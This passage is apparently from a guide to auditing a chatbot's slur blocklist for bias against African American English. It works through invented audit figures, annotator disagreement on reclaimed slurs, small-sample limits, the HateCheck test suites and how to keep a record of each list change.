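That comes to about 1.5 to 2.5 points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The formula assumes that the answers are independent. If the chatbot had written all 5,000 from only 40 prompts, many would share the same words and the true uncertainty would be larger.

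In ordinary traffic, the word for a garden tool caused more errors than any other entry, but it added nothing to the difference between the dialects. Most of that difference came from the reclaimed slur and the word for a female dog.

| Entry (invented figures) | AAE answers blocked | Mainstream answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Garden tool | 10 | 10 |
| Reclaimed racial slur | 70 | 5 |
| Female dog | 35 | 15 |
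| Narrow gap | 5 | 5 |
| All others | 30 | 15 |

The company considers three changes. It could delete the entries for the garden tool and the narrow gap. It could also delete the reclaimed slur and the word for a female dog, or demote those two so that an answer matching either one gets a second check instead of being blocked. The last row of the next table shows the results for a hypothetical second check that releases 80 of the 105 AAE answers and 16 of the 20 mainstream ones, and still blocks 400 of the 510 hateful answers that the two entries caught in ordinary traffic. For simplicity, no answer in this example matches more than one entry, and the original recall is 60%.

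| Version of the list (invented figures) | AAE blocked | Mainstream blocked | Difference | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0% | 1.0% | 2.0 points | 60% |
| Without the tool and the gap | 2.7% | 0.7% | 2.0 points | 56% |
| Without all four entries | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3 points | 41% |
| Tool and gap deleted, other two demoted | 1.1% | 0.4% | 0.7 points | 53% |

Deleting the entries for the garden tool and the narrow gap is an easy decision because it prevents about 2,178 wrong blocks a month and lets through about 122 more hateful answers. But the absolute difference in wrong-block rates between the dialects stays the same, and the AAE rate goes from three times the mainstream rate to nearly four times. If a company reported only its total errors, it would show a large improvement that AAE speakers would hardly notice.

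Deleting all four almost closes the gap but loses nearly a third of the hate the list used to catch. Demoting the two contested words looks like the best compromise, if the second check works as well as assumed in the table. The company shouldn't count on that, because the models Chance and Chang tested did worst on language reclaimed by Black communities. When the researchers told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language is allowed, its average estimate of how likely a post was to break the rules fell by 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones. A human reviewer may be the only adequate second check for this word.

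The company can compare how these versions affect recall without knowing the original recall. The total number of hateful answers is the same whichever version it uses, so if the list catches 6% fewer of them than before, its recall falls by 6% of its original value.

After editing the list, the auditors should repeat the comparison on new test answers. They chose which entries to change by looking at the first 10,000 answers, so the edited list will probably do better on those than on others.

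### Are the two sets comparable?

A difference in subject matter could produce the same totals even if the list treated both dialects the same. For example, the AAE set might contain 2,000 song lyrics and the mainstream set only 400, with the list blocking lyrics and other text at the same rates in both.

| Invented figures | Blocked | AAE answers | AAE blocks | Mainstream answers | Mainstream blocks |
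|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyrics | 6.75% | 2,000 | 135 | 400 | 27 |
| Everything else | 0.5% | 3,000 | 15 | 4,600 | 23 |
| Total | | 5,000 | 150 | 5,000 | 50 |

Here the difference comes entirely from the number of lyrics. To rule out this kind of effect, the company should ask for the same kinds of text on the same subjects in both dialects and compare the rates within each kind.

Existing paired texts don't always isolate dialect. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025) criticises a widely used set of AAE tweets paired with mainstream versions, because the instructions for writing those versions also called for changes in vocabulary and formality. An auditor using these pairs could mistake the effect of slang for the effect of dialect.

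For a blocklist, though, matching the vocabulary would hide any bias. If both versions of every text contained the same listed words, the list would block them equally often, whatever was on it. The company should match subject, genre, length and formality, but let each dialect use its own words.

*Silently Correct* describes a newer collection, REAL-AAE, which starts from real tweets because earlier work found that artificial AAE understates the effects of dialect. A Google model translated 17,479 tweets into standard English and back. Three native AAE speakers checked 2,000 of the results and agreed 91.3% of the time on whether the meaning had survived. The translator's safety filter blocked only 10 of the original tweets, but those may be the ones a blocklist auditor most needs. The translator may also have replaced a reclaimed slur with "friend", so an auditor should check how it handled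 the listed words before using the pairs.

### When the judges disagree

The audit has assumed that each answer is either acceptable or not. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found that this assumption is weak for reclaimed slurs. They collected the 300 posts that Chance and Chang later used and had 21 members of the affected communities annotate them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement was 0.06 for the slur reclaimed by Black communities, 0.15 for the homophobic one and 0.21 for the misogynistic one. Based on interviews, annotators' differing life experiences seemed to explain some of the disagreement.

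The annotators came from networks for people in AI research and had no training for the task, so another group might agree more. But their disagreement is a good reason not to let one AAE speaker decide what all AAE speakers find acceptable.

In the invented audit, five speakers judge each of the 50 matches for the reclaimed slur. A majority finds 40 of them acceptable, but only 22 are acceptable to all five. The entry therefore causes about 960 wrong blocks a month under majority rule, or about 528 if all five must agree. The company should report both figures, though either is high enough to justify a second check.

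Some disagreement comes from prejudice. Sabadin and colleagues summarise a 2022 study by Sap and others, which found that annotators with more racist beliefs were less likely than others to call anti-Black language toxic and more likely to call AAE toxic. Adding more judges from the general public would make the average more stable but would not remove that bias.

### Groups too small to measure

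Suppose the company also wants to check Gullah, a creole language spoken on the coast of South Carolina and Georgia, and can collect only 100 acceptable answers. The list blocks three of them, or 3%, the same rate as for AAE, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The list might block acceptable answers in Gullah about as often as those in mainstream English, or eight times as often.

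To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 3% and 1%, the company would need nearly 800 answers in each variety. If it can't get them, it should say that it doesn't know whether the rates differ, because "no significant difference" from 100 answers would sound like evidence that the list is unbiased. It can still show the three blocked answers to Gullah speakers and, without a statistical test, correct any bad entries they find, such as one that blocks the ordinary word for a relative.

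### Ready-made tests

Targeted test sentences can reveal errors that are too rare to find in a month's traffic. *HateCheck*, the set of 3,728 English sentences by Röttger and colleagues, is the best model for designing them. The team interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, drew up 59 possible tests from the interviews and earlier research, and kept 29. Eighteen cover kinds of hate, and 11 cover harmless text that resembles it. The most useful ones for a list of slurs are these:

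| Kind of sentence in *HateCheck* | Sentences | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful use of a slur | 144 | block |
| A harmless word spelled like a slur | 30 | allow |
| A reclaimed slur | 81 | allow |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 173 | allow |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate without quoting it | 141 | allow |

A list that contains the slurs the team chose will do well on the first row and badly on the third, and a list without them will do the reverse. The overall score therefore mostly reflects which of those slurs are on the list. An auditor should copy the test's design and fill it with the list's own entries. For each contested entry, the company could write a hateful sentence, a quotation in a history lesson, a reclaimed use and a reply condemning the word. The new quotations need to contain listed words, because the published example of counter-speech quotes "scum",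 which a list of slurs would let through anyway.

The sentences are also deliberately clear-cut. Röttger and colleagues left out humour because people disagree about it, and they dropped 173 sentences because annotators disagreed about the sentence itself or another from the same template. They warn that passing a test shows only the absence of one weakness.

A model can also score well overall but still do poorly on one type of sentence. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) ran *HateCheck* on four current language models in September 2026. All four scored above 95% when their accuracy on hateful sentences was averaged with their accuracy on harmless ones. Yet one of them, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, flagged 27 of the 173 sentences that quote hate to oppose it.

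Wang and Song also show how to compare groups fairly. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and no more than 3.6% of those about any other group, but this comparison is uneven because *HateCheck* includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups. When sentences differed only in the group named, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points. With the wording matched in the same way, Hy4 Preview still missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 points more often than those about other groups, often treating them as a personal dislike. If the invented company used such a model for its second check, it could reduce wrong blocks while protecting women less than other groups.

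For other languages, *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) offers 36,582 sentences in ten languages, with 25 tests for Mandarin and 27 for each of the others. Native-speaking experts adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally, and chose seven groups to suit each language. The dataset omits reclaimed slurs and harmless words spelled like slurs, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents for the English examples. Blocklists get these cases wrong, so an auditor has to write tests for them in each language.

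Newer test sets fill some of these gaps:

- MultiPRIDE, a 2026 competition, used English, Spanish and Italian tweets containing slurs that LGBTQ+ people have reclaimed. According to *KIT-TIP-NLP at MultiPride* (2026), it has far fewer reclaimed examples than others. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (2026) describes an entry that estimated from tweets and profiles whether the author was LGBTQ+. It did about as well as a standard model without that information, which is a poor reward for guessing people's sexuality.
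- *SLAyiNG*, the collection of queer slang, has a public part that contains only harmless examples and can therefore measure false positives but not recall. A smaller set of 790 examples, half of them harmful, can measure both.
- *Not Safe for All* (2026) tests the safety filters of image generators in five varieties of English, including AAE, Jamaican English and Indian English. One filter flagged too many harmless AAE prompts, while another missed harmful ones, so an audit that counted only one kind of error could have passed either filter.

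### A record for every change

The company finishes by writing down each change in a form that the next auditor can check. This is its record for the reclaimed slur:

| Field | Record (invented) |
|---|---|
| Change | Demoted from "block" to "human review" |
| Reason | Most blocks stopped reclaimed use in users' own writing or in dialogue they had asked for |
| Source | Came from a public word list in 2024; user complaints and the November 2026 audit prompted the change |
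| Region | United States only; other regions keep "block" until local speakers have reviewed it |
| Owner | The US language lead, who consults a panel of AAE speakers |
| Test result | Majority found 40 of 50 blocks wrong, all five judges 22; review released 55 of 70 AAE test answers and still stopped about 190 of 240 hateful ones |
| Review date | June 2027, or sooner if complaints about the word double |

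Each entry's owner should be a named person or post, because an entry that belongs to "the safety team" can go unreviewed for years. The test result should include the hate that the change lets through. Otherwise, the first person to see a hateful answer containing the word will probably restore the block without knowing what harm the block had done.

Deleted entries need records too. The garden tool's name was probably added when someone merged a public list into the company's own. Without a note explaining why it was removed, the next merge will add it again.
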